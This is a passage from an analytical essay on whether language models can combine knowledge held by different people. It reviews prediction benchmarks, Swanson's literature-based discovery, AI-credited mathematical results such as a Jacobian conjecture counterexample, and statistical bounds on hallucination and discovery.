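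A model that learned only from French–English and English–German pairs might lose the distinction too, because no pair connected *tu* with *du*. Distinctions that English lacks would therefore be good test items. If a model translated them more accurately than a chain without notes, it would have to use more than its English examples.

If a model translates correctly between two languages with no common speaker, pooling is the natural explanation. The model would also meet the super-strong standard, which compares it with the best person on each question, because no single person could do better than guess. As with the house that A and B couldn't price, this advantage lasts only until someone who knows one language talks to someone who knows the other. The Google result shows that such translation is possible, but Cunningham's claim also requires it to be reliable.

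### Neuroscience results

Even if nobody has done an experiment, earlier papers may make one result much more likely than another. If no single reader knows all of those papers, predicting the result is partly a pooled question, not only one that needs a new observation.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested such predictions with a benchmark called BrainBench. They took 200 recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, and neuroscientists wrote a second version of each with a substantially different result. The models and the human experts then had to pick the original. The researchers didn't ask the models a question. They calculated each version's perplexity, which measures how much the text surprises a model:

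perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σᵢ ln *P*(*tᵢ* | earlier tokens)).

*N* is the number of tokens and *P* is the probability the model gave each token *tᵢ*. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. This method is closer to Cunningham's prompt that begins an astronomical record than to his prompt that asks where Venus will be.

Models averaged 81.4% and the 171 experts averaged 63.4%. Counting only answers from people in the top 20% for self-reported expertise on the item raised the human average to 66.2%. Versions of the models trained only to predict text did better than versions tuned for conversation, so this result is due to imitation training.

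Luo and colleagues also looked for signs that the models had memorized the abstracts, by comparing how predictable each passage was to a model with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. By this measure, the models showed signs of having memorized the Gettysburg Address but not BrainBench. But for models whose training data are public, the measure gave similar values for passages inside and outside the training data, so it might miss an abstract that a model had read only once. As a second check, they compared results by publication date. If earlier papers had been more likely to leak into the training data, the models might have done better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, but they did not.

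The models may just be averaging away the experts' errors. The 63.4% is an average over individual experts, so a vote among them might have done much better. If each expert had a 63.4% chance of being right on every item, and their errors were independent, a majority of eleven would be right about 82% of the time, slightly more often than the models.

Real experts share many of their errors. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* reports how 15 people with at least two years' experience of A/B tests, which compare two versions of something such as a web page, predicted the results of 50 of them. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) gives their accuracy as 48.5%, about what guessing would achieve, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. For *n* people whose answers have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent opinions is

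*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.54, the 15 experts were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and even those would have done no better than chance.

BrainBench also provides direct evidence that the models did not just average the experts' intuitions. If they had, the same items should have been hard for the models and the experts. Item difficulty correlated at only 0.15 between a model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between one model and another.

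Statistical patterns in the text are a more plausible explanation. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench, and concluded that language models are general learners of patterns. The patterns extend beyond the wording of the results, since models did much worse when Luo and colleagues showed them only the altered sentences. They also did worse when sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield replaced the surrounding text.

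But that surrounding text may give away the result. Researchers write an abstract's opening after they know what they found, and they mention the ideas that the finding bears on. Someone planning an experiment wouldn't have this help. BrainBench therefore shows that models are better than individual neuroscientists at recognizing which result fits an abstract. That meets the weak standard, which compares a model with the average person. The super-strong standard doesn't work here, because it rewards lucky guesses.

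### Which machine-learning idea will win?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, consider BrainBench easy, partly because even a small fine-tuned model scores above 80% on a task of this kind. They wanted a test that didn't use abstracts written around a result. Their system reads summaries of two research ideas, such as two ways to get past a chatbot's safety training, and predicts which idea will do better on a set of benchmarks. The summaries leave out the results.

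The system combines a search for earlier papers with a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 pairs of ideas and their outcomes. To prevent recall, at least one idea in each test pair came out after GPT-4.1's June 2024 cutoff, and the search covered only papers from before then.

| Test pairs | System's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1,585 from published papers | 77.0% | GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning: about 52% |
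| 45 on language processing | 64.4% | Vote of five experts: 48.9%. Best expert on each topic: 60.0% |
| 33 from unpublished projects | 63.6% | None |

The comparison with people rests on few cases. On the 45 pairs, the system got 29 right, the experts' votes got 22 and the best experts got 27, so the system meets the strong standard by only two pairs. Wen and colleagues chose the best expert on each topic using the same pairs, so luck probably raised the best experts' score. The unpublished projects protect best against recall, because neither the ideas nor the results had appeared on the internet. But the system got 21 of those 33 right, and someone guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

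Averaging can't explain the system's success, because combining the votes of people who are guessing only produces another guess. GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on measured outcomes, so it learned from records of what happened rather than learning to imitate the experts' judgments.

Imitation training alone may give a model some ability here, even though the models without this fine-tuning scored close to 50%. Wen and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and marked a model wrong if it changed its answer, so a model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%.

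Some of the system's accuracy comes from superficial regularities. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest features that the system might favour, such as heavier mathematics, and kept 289 of them. The system averaged 81.3% accuracy on pairs where a feature pointed to the winning idea and 68.5% where it didn't. Since 68.5% is well above half, none of these features alone explains the result, though Wen and colleagues can't rule out others. The system was about as accurate when the older idea won as when the newer one did, which suggests it wasn't just relying on papers' tendency to report that their own new method wins.

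The experts also had no chance to study the 6,000 training pairs. They took an average of 9.1 minutes to judge a pair, so reading all 6,000 at that speed would take about 910 hours, or roughly 23 working weeks. A patient person who did this might learn the same patterns. The predictions probably draw on many people's results, but the test doesn't show that one person couldn't make them with the same preparation.

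Later work also suggests that past results matter more than model size. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models fine-tuned on past outcomes matched or beat frontier models at a similar task. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of experiments in nine research environments. Giving models the results of earlier experiments in an environment raised the correlation between their ranking of untried changes there and the true ranking by 0.27. Providing these results could help more than switching to another model or having the model reason for longer. Knowledge from other environments helped too, which is interpolation in Cunningham's broad sense. But a single research group could have read all the records, so these improvements needn't involve pooled questions either.

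### How will people respond?

Social-science experiments are unusual because their results consist of what people say. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers of people with various backgrounds, both with and without the message that each experiment was testing. The predicted effect of a message was

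average simulated answer with the message − average simulated answer without it.

Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. In a revised version of the study, published in *Nature* in July 2026, the correlation remained high for experiments whose results weren't public by GPT-4's cutoff date, which makes recall an unlikely explanation.

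These are pooled questions about people's own answers. Each person knows roughly how they would answer, but nobody knows the average answer of a whole country. The ideal-predictor objection, that a perfect imitator would repeat people's ignorance, doesn't apply here because the imitator is supposed to repeat it. If Americans misunderstand a message about taxes, a good prediction includes the misunderstanding. The result is therefore good evidence that models can aggregate what people would say, but poor evidence that they can infer things about the rest of the world that people have missed.

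The correlation also doesn't reflect a large error in the predictions. *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz, reports that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, and that human forecasters made the same mistake. Doubling every prediction doesn't change a correlation, but it does change the squared error, which Cunningham's standards use. If a message moves opinion by 2 points and the model predicts 4, it is off by 2 points, as much as someone who predicts no effect. Halving the predictions would greatly reduce the error, but researchers could only have learned to do this from experiments.

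According to taz, GPT-4 was also much less accurate on 15 large studies that included field experiments. The economist Steve Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone. The model and the forecasters must therefore have made partly different errors, so each had some useful information that the other lacked. Bickley also warns that the predictions may reflect pattern-matching rather than insight into why people respond as they do.

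### Wider tests of foresight

Two benchmarks from 2026 cover many more sciences, with less impressive results. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned 4,760 advances from eight disciplines into forecasting questions. GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time when choosing which of four approaches would lead to an advance after its cutoff date. It did no better than a coin flip, at 49.1%, when predicting whether a described advance would happen.

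The second figure is weaker evidence against foresight than it seems, because GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on advances from before its cutoff, many of which it could have read about. In one example, it answered "no" on the grounds that a very specific finding about painkillers in mice was unlikely to appear by the deadline. That would be sensible for nearly any question so specific, but Wu and colleagues had built this one from a finding that did appear.

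The first figure may overstate the model's ability, because the model only had to recognize the right approach in a list, which spared it much of the search for relevant facts. When models had to propose an approach themselves, GPT-5.4's proposals scored highest for resemblance to the one that had worked, but got only 3.3 out of 10. The model often proposed something feasible that was not what the scientists went on to do.

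*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) compared 15 models with people on 405 questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. A separate group of experts provided the human answers. Some questions were multiple-choice, and others asked for a number or a written prediction. The models scored between 14% and 26%, and the experts about 20%. The best models therefore narrowly met the weak standard, though about three quarters of their answers were wrong.

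The questions came from papers published after 31 March 2025, which Sehwag and colleagues say is later than the models' training cutoffs. That may not be true of the newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.2, because Wu and colleagues give its successor, GPT-5.4, a cutoff of August 2025. If any models had seen some of the papers in training, even their low scores could overstate how well they answer new questions.

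Missing background facts explain only a little of the difficulty. Giving the models relevant findings that experts had picked from earlier papers raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. When the models wrote their own background notes, their accuracy often fell, because the notes introduced irrelevant details and misleading assumptions. This suggests that models may struggle with questions that require combining facts from different people when the wording doesn't reveal which facts to combine.

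The experts' main advantage was knowing which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered unpredictable without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their predictability ratings. A researcher could therefore use the experts' ratings to decide which of their predictions to act on, but couldn't use the models' ratings that way.

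Other measures may still indicate a model's reliability better than its self-reports do. On BrainBench, models were more likely to be right when the two versions differed more in perplexity. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* also describes a language-model judge that can decline to answer. When the judge answered only half of the A/B tests, it scored 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the experts, who answered nearly all of theirs, scored −0.03. SciPredict relied on self-reports. Measuring perplexity instead might give better warnings of wrong predictions, but for an experiment nobody has done, someone would first have to write out the possible results for the model to compare.

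## What do the discoveries credited to models show?

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, answered a real pooled question without a language model. He proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers and toes lose much of their blood supply in the cold. Nobody had suggested this before, but the premises were already in print in two sets of medical articles, one on the blood of people with Raynaud's and the other on what fish oil does to blood.

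Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes it as published knowledge that goes unnoticed because researchers in separate fields are unaware of one another. His case is a useful standard for judging discoveries credited to models, because anyone can look up the facts he combined and see who published them.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

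*EpiphaNet*, which presents a search tool for biomedical researchers, describes the steps. Searching for Raynaud's turned up a few reports that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red cells unusually stiff. The next search looked for articles on these blood properties that didn't mention Raynaud's in their titles. Some showed that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. In general, if some articles connect A with B and others connect B with C, together they may connect A with C.

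This order may have been reconstructed afterwards. A search can start from the disease alone and look for any treatment, or start from both the disease and a suspected treatment and look for what links them. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* points out that Swanson did not use the first kind of search, which is much harder. When the paper's program ranked possible connections by the number of links they shared with Raynaud's, fish oil came 1,025th.

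*Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* repeated the search using only records from before 1986, and trained a program to discard unhelpful links. Fish oil ranked between 45th and 141st, depending on the settings, so someone testing the candidates in order would have had to run at least 44 other trials first. The experiments with fictional couples did not have this problem, because their questions indicated which facts to combine.

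Swanson's premises also didn't prove his conclusion. Thick blood might be a result of Raynaud's rather than a cause, or the effect of the oil might be too small to matter. Together, the premises suggested that fish oil was worth trying, but finding out whether it worked required a new observation. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, reports that doctors at Albany Medical College then ran a controlled trial with 32 patients and concluded that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure". That supports the hypothesis, but the trial was small.

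Swanson, who was not a physician, found the connection by reading material available to anyone. One person with a library and enough time could therefore form the hypothesis, even though it went beyond what specialists in either field knew.

### Had models found anything new by 2025?

On the forum LessWrong, Cole Wyeth claimed that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science", despite apparently having memorized more than any human could. In response, Abram Demski asked for counterexamples and offered one he had heard second-hand. A chemist couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work and found no solution online. A language model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change, which worked. The chemist assumed the model had read this somewhere, but couldn't find it online even when he knew what to look for.

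If the story is true, it is much like Swanson's case. Demski tentatively suggests that the model combined ideas from loosely related areas of chemistry, and the laboratory provided the check. But the chemist and the compound are unnamed, and one person's unsuccessful search is weak evidence that nobody had published the answer.

Wyeth said he would accept a proof of any open mathematical conjecture, as long as nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose. One commenter suggested FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind that had found a record "cap set". A cap set is a set of points in a grid in which no three points lie on a line, where lines can wrap around the edges. FunSearch's set has 512 points, in a grid with eight dimensions and three positions along each. A language model wrote millions of programs as part of an evolutionary search, and a few of them produced the set. A computer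 can easily check the set, because there are about 22 million ways to choose three of its points.

A sceptic in the discussion replied that a larger system had proved the result, and that the model had only written programs. The system also needed a program to check the model's attempts, because only a few of the millions worked.

Another example was a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez. In its appendix, they credit language models with an interesting conjecture and with a clearer proof than their own, which they picked out from many wrong ones. Wyeth objected that people had proved the result first. Another commenter argued that mathematicians also think up many half-baked ideas and reject most of them, so a model that supplies the ideas deserves part of the credit. That seems a fair way to share credit, but the reliability Cunningham claimed for models came from the authors' filtering.

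### A hypothesis its authors already had

Google's AI co-scientist combines a language model with literature searches and repeated rounds of review. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had worked out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, but had not yet published the explanation. They put the question to the system, which returned five hypotheses. One matched their own, and they thought another, which they hadn't considered, was worth investigating.

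Commenters disagreed about whether the extra hypotheses made this more or less impressive. The answer depends on how many explanations were plausible to begin with. If there were 20, five different random guesses would include the right one a quarter of the time, but if there were thousands, a match would be very unlikely to be luck.

One commenter then found an article reporting that the team had published a related finding earlier and had given it to the system. The commenter suspected that the researchers had supplied many clues and chosen a problem they already knew had a good answer. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Alien Space of Science* that the co-scientist and similar systems often start from a concept, paper or problem that a person supplies.

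The team's experiments tested the matching hypothesis. The team hadn't published it, so the model probably didn't recall it and may well have inferred the answer from what it was given. But a single team had the related finding, the problem and the answer, so the question wasn't one that pooled knowledge held by different people.

### The Jacobian counterexample

By the summer of 2026, a model had met Wyeth's standard. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its partial derivatives, measures how the map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never folds or crushes space near any point. The conjecture was that another polynomial map can always undo such a map.

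On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted this map, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5:

*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ( (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),
*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),
2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z* ).

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. A map that sends three points to one has no inverse, so the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. It is still open in two dimensions.

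Readers can accept the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture without trusting the model. Roytburg's (2026) Fortune article, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who heard the news the next morning and found that someone had already checked the result in Lean, a computer language for verifying proofs. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it independently with another such system, Isabelle.

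The model is also very unlikely to have recalled the counterexample. Arno van den Essen had worked on the problem since 1985 and written a book about it, so he would almost certainly have known of any earlier published counterexample. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) describes how he learned of the map from a former student's email.

*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) uses a rough count to show that blind search is an unlikely explanation too. Three polynomials of degree seven in three variables have 360 coefficients in total. Their Jacobian determinant can have degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients must vanish for it to be constant. (Tao's post gives 1,299, a small slip, and compares it with the 120 coefficients of a single polynomial.) Coefficients chosen at random would almost never meet all these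 conditions.

Once mathematicians had the map, they soon found why it works. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits the explanation to David Speyer, four days after Alpöge's post. The explanation starts with a different map, which takes a point on a plane curve and a distance along the tangent there, and gives the point you reach. Two tangents to a parabola pass through any point outside it, so different inputs can lead to the same point. The determinant of this map isn't constant, but moving to three dimensions and making a suitable change of variables cancels the part that varies. Gao calls the mechanism "strikingly classical".

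Van den Essen found a route that needs even less theory. He starts with the polynomial *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z* as one component, assumes that *z* appears only to the first power in the other two, and makes the simplest choice at each step. The conditions then reduce to equations in a few unknown numbers. The last equation is 9*λ*² + 12*λ* + 4 = 0, which gives *λ* = −2/3, and the result is Alpöge's map in different coordinates. But van den Essen chose his starting polynomial after looking at Alpöge's. The 87 years of failure suggest that even an elementary route can be very hard to find without knowing where it leads.

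The counterexample doesn't answer a pooled question, even though it connects tangents to plane curves with a problem about polynomial maps. Specialists in the conjecture already knew about tangents, or could have looked them up in a textbook. They lacked the idea of using tangents this way, not a fact that only someone else knew. The counterexample is therefore new only in the weak sense that nobody had worked it out.

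It's also uncertain whether the model thought of tangents at all. Van den Essen writes that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge found the map, apart from his use of AI. The model might have connected ideas from different fields, or it might have tried many simple forms like van den Essen's and calculated the determinant each time. Training on checked answers would probably help with either approach.

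People also contributed to the result. In a post reproduced in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Alpöge thanks the mathematician Akhil Mathew for asking about the conjecture. Roytburg adds that Alpöge had spent a decade using algorithms on problems of this kind. Choosing to look for a counterexample instead of a proof may have mattered a lot, because one map is enough to refute the conjecture and is easy to check. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg told Mashable that the result mostly shows there are "a lot of polynomials". Given Tao's count, that understates the result, but a long proof would be a better test of sustained reasoning. Buzzard told Fortune that models could not yet write a delicate proof of 150 pages, because they tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text.

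### An attempt on the Riemann hypothesis

Another of Anthropic's results depended less on an expert's choice of problem. The Riemann hypothesis, open for nearly 170 years, is about where a function closely related to the prime numbers equals zero. According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that employees told the model to "believe in yourself" after the first run failed.

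The model improved a known lower bound related to the hypothesis, but it didn't prove the hypothesis. The work took two sessions and 31 million tokens of output, or about 23 million words at three quarters of a word per token. The model began by generating and trying 650 ideas.

Buzzard had told Fortune in July that the questions machines generate are boring, obviously true or obviously false. The bound is some evidence against that, because Sumner named only the hypothesis and the model arrived at a more manageable result. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Axios that Claude's work showed AI can do interesting research beyond "just solving specific problems that are fed into it". Still, looking for a partial result on a famous problem is standard practice and easier than finding a good question nobody has asked.

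Anthropic says the result rests on "important prior work", to which Claude added a new way of handling a quadratic form, an expression built from squares and products of variables. An expert who had read the same papers might have made the same addition, but according to Scientific American, most serious mathematicians would never attempt the Riemann hypothesis because they consider it a waste of time. A model has no career to protect and doesn't need to stay interested through hundreds of failures. So the result may be new because of the effort that went into it, rather than because it required knowledge that no single person had.

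Anthropic also published Claude's explanation of how it reached the result. This could help show which earlier ideas the model used, but a model's account of its reasoning can be tidier than the reasoning itself. A better test would be to withhold one of the earlier papers from training and see whether the model still finds the bound.

### How much faster are discoveries coming?

Individual discoveries are weak evidence of how often models succeed, because nobody announces the failures. METR therefore compared rates of discovery before and after January 2026. In 2026, AI helped settle all or part of three problems from well-known lists in mathematics. One was the Jacobian conjecture. The other two came from a list of 100 problems by the mathematician Ben Green. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled one, and OpenAI's Astra settled half of the other by constructing a non-sofic group, a kind of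 algebraic object.

METR calls this weak evidence of acceleration, and a quick calculation supports that. Mathematicians resolved 13 of Green's problems from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. In roughly the first eight months of 2026, they and the models resolved three, counting the half and a problem that METR doesn't attribute to AI. At the old rate, about one in eight such periods would have three or more by chance. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server also rose, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but METR warns that counting papers doesn't measure discoveries.

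Software vulnerabilities show a much clearer change:

| Software | Vulnerabilities in all of 2025 | In 2026, up to the date given | Of these, marked as found with AI or by AI firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | at least 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 26 |

AI accounts for most of the increase for cURL and OpenSSL, but only a small part for Firefox and Microsoft, unless many finders there didn't mention using it. The new discoveries are less serious on average. Of the 15 vulnerabilities in cURL marked as AI finds, 12 had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. Databases of vulnerabilities that attackers have used are growing much more slowly.

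Most of these discoveries don't involve pooled questions. The evidence for a flaw is usually in the program's code, and a model can read all of it in the prompt or with its tools. A patient programmer could find the same flaw and run an attack to test whether it is real. The models mainly add the ability to read a lot of code with little human effort.

In its third group of measures, which covers faster algorithms, METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series, including data compression, chess programs and the time it takes to train a small language model. AI had made five contributions to the training record, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the overall progress. These results don't fit the idea that models discover things wherever a computer can check the answer, because faster algorithms are also easy to check. METR finds this puzzling and suggests several explanations.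 People may have spent much more on searching for vulnerabilities, for example, or AI companies may be keeping their best optimizations secret.

METR also quotes several claims that models made discoveries without expert guidance. When Anthropic tested its model Mythos Preview, the prompt essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability in a program, and engineers with no formal security training had working exploits by the next morning. METR cautions that even when a prompt is simple, expertise may have gone into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer. Sumner needed no mathematics to write his prompt, but he chose a problem that mathematicians had made famous, and confirming that the new bound was right required mathematics.

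### How much of this is imitation?

In April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorized nearly every known fact had not, as far as he knew, made a single discovery. Models have since been credited with discoveries, which METR tentatively attributes to the shift to training against the real world. If METR is right, the earlier lack of discoveries is a problem for Cunningham's claim. Models had been imitating the public record for years, so if it contained many pooled answers that a model could simply state, people should have noticed more of them.

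Evidence may be missing for two reasons. A model may need to be asked the right question, and somebody who doesn't suspect a connection between fish oil and Raynaud's won't ask about it. People may also have received pooled answers without recognizing them, like the chemist in Demski's story, who at first thought the model had read its suggestion somewhere. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence that a model can infer what no single person has.

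Someone would have to test a version of the model from before its reinforcement training to credit imitation with the Jacobian map, giving it the same problem, number of attempts and tools. If that version also found the map, the reinforcement training would not have been necessary. The checker would still have been necessary unless the model could tell its correct map from its failures.

These cases refute the claim that language models can only repeat what people have already concluded. Nobody had written down the Jacobian map, and its determinant is −2 regardless of how it was found. But the best-verified discoveries come from mathematics and software, where a specialist often already has every premise and mainly lacks time or the right idea. A case like Swanson's would be much better evidence of pooling, but checking a hypothesis about a disease takes a clinical trial, and few people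 will pay to test every suggestion a model makes.

### Ideas that researchers are unlikely to propose

Artiles and colleagues tried to find missing connections directly. They argue that language models asked for novel research ideas tend to combine whatever is already fashionable. One would expect this from a good imitator of researchers. To avoid it, they built a system that looks for combinations of ideas that fit together but that no existing group of researchers is likely to propose.

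They took 16,068 papers on language models and reduced their methods to 273 recurring "idea atoms", such as a particular training technique. A small transformer learned which atoms tend to appear in the same paper, which gives each combination a coherence score. A second network compared the combination with the past work of 39,791 authors. Its availability score is the median similarity to the closest few authors, so that one very versatile researcher can't make an idea count as available. The system then ranks each combination *S* by

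*F*(*S*) = (1 − *β*)*z_C*(*S*) + *βz_U*(*S*),

where *z_C* is the coherence score, *z_U* is the negative of the availability score (both on a common scale), and *β* sets how far to move away from what researchers already do. With *β* at 0.7, they scored all 3,353,896 possible combinations of three atoms and kept the best 300. Claude Opus 4.7 turned each of these into a short proposal.

For comparison, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose combinations from the same list of atoms. The new system's proposals were more varied, and human experts rated them as highly, on average, as the better model's. So the models could write up unusual combinations well enough once something else had selected them.

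In a stricter test, Artiles and colleagues built the system using only data from before 2025 and checked whether it could anticipate combinations in papers from 2025. When it selected less than 1% of the possible combinations, it found 35.9 times as many of the real ones as chance would, which is at most about 36% of them. For strictly novel combinations, its best result was only 3.24 times chance, even when it gave extra weight to unavailability. The system is therefore much better at predicting what researchers will do next in general than at predicting which strictly novel combinations they will try. The test also can't measure success on ideas that nobody would propose, because it only counts combinations that researchers did propose.

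A high coherence score means that a combination resembles those in published papers, which doesn't amount to an inference either. Swanson, by contrast, had a reason to expect that fish oil would help. Artiles and colleagues left experimental results out of their atoms because they held that results depend on their circumstances and can't be meaningfully recombined. But Swanson's premises were experimental results, some from measurements of patients' blood and others from measurements of blood after people took fish oil.

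## How often is an answer beyond the record right?

When a language model states something that its training data never stated, it may have made a discovery or an error. It can do either only if it gives some probability to statements it has never seen. A model that gave them none could only repeat its sources, so it would make no discoveries and no new errors. How much probability a good predictor should give them depends on how much of the world is missing from the record. Statisticians can estimate how much is missing without knowing what is missing.

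### Facts that appear only once

Suppose a village archive contains 1,000 notes with one fact each, and 200 of these facts appear in only one note. A fact that occurs exactly once in the training data is a monofact, so the archive's monofact rate is 20%. If you take out a note at random and read the other 999, there is a 20% chance that the missing note contains something you haven't read. The next note that somebody writes should therefore also have about a 20% chance of containing a new fact. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953:

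probability that the next fact is new ≈ number of monofacts / number of documents.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use this estimate to show how often a calibrated model must state falsehoods. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. They call a language model calibrated if the statements it writes with a given probability appear in real text, on average, with that same probability. A calibrated model trained on the archive should therefore write something that isn't in the archive about 20% of the time.

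Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can predict. False statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones, so almost everything the model adds to the archive will be false. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, then for at least 99% of training sets

share of false statements ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*,

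where *n* is the number of documents. The village archive is too small for this to guarantee anything, because 7/√1,000 is already 0.22. With a million documents, the same monofact rate, perfect calibration and a million falsehoods for each fact, at least 19% of the model's statements would be false. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, note that the last two terms are negligible for realistic amounts of data, which leaves the monofact rate and the miscalibration.

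A badly calibrated model can make fewer false statements than the bound requires. A model that only repeated the archive would add no false statements, but it would underestimate how often new notes contain new facts. Kalai and Vempala suggest that further training after pretraining has a similar effect, reducing false statements but worsening calibration. Predicting people again conflicts with being right, because a model that predicts village notes well has to make up plausible lunches.

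Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that under weaker assumptions the bound's error term grows with the number of documents, so for a large enough corpus the bound no longer guarantees a minimum level of false statements. A model trained on such a corpus may still make them.

The bound also doesn't apply to what Kalai and Vempala call systematic facts, such as 17 < 252,395, which follow from rules a model can learn. Pooled answers that follow from the record, such as the age of the well, are also systematic, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. If it does, it has failed to combine the facts, as the models trained on fictional couples did when they had to answer immediately.

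### Discoveries and errors on the frontier

Many questions fall between these two kinds. For example, the published facts made Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis plausible but did not prove it. Kalai and Vempala's assumptions exclude such cases. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and falsehoods outnumber truths by a million to one, each statement has about a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

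*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a frontier of unseen statements whose chance of being true, given the training data, lies between two numbers, α and β. The statements beyond the frontier are called arbitrary, and almost all of them are false. The paper groups unseen statements that the data already settle with the observed ones and calls them all obvious. The age of the well is obvious by that definition, although neither villager knows it.

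Let γ be the average chance that a frontier statement is true, weighted by how often the model writes each one. Then

expected discoveries / expected errors = γ/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.5 the model makes one error for each discovery, and at γ = 0.1 it makes nine. This is little more than arithmetic, but it holds however a model learns from the same data. A model can raise γ by writing the more likely candidates more often, but it can't raise γ above β.

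Uzunoglu and colleagues also derive a ceiling on discoveries as a share of everything the model writes. With monofact rate μ, calibration error *c* and *N* training documents, and allowing a probability δ that the bound fails,

expected share of discoveries ≤ β(μ + *c* + √(3 ln(3/δ)/*N*)).

The probability that the model gives the frontier is at most the true probability of unseen facts plus the model's calibration error, and at most a fraction β of this goes to truths. If β is 0.5, the monofact rate is 0.20 and the calibration error is 0.02, the ceiling is 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11 before allowing for sampling error. With δ = 0.05, including sampling error raises the ceiling to about 0.13 for 10,000 documents, but it stays at about 0.11 for a million.

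The ceiling limits how many discoveries a model makes, not how often its new statements are true. A higher monofact rate leaves more room for both discoveries and errors. Calibration error also raises the ceiling. For example, a model that wrote only frontier conjectures would predict ordinary text very badly, but up to a fraction β of its output could be discoveries.

There is also a floor:

expected share of discoveries ≥ α(1 − ρ)(μ − *c* − 3*e*⁻ᵐ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/*N*)).

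Here *e*⁻ᵐ is the largest possible ratio of true statements to arbitrary ones, and ρ is the leakage, the share of the model's unseen statements that are arbitrary and not on the frontier. If the monofact rate and calibration error stay the same, and α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the floor is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.009 before the last two terms. The model might therefore make from less than one to eleven discoveries per hundred statements. If all its unseen statements are arbitrary, the floor is zero, as in Kalai and Vempala's setting.

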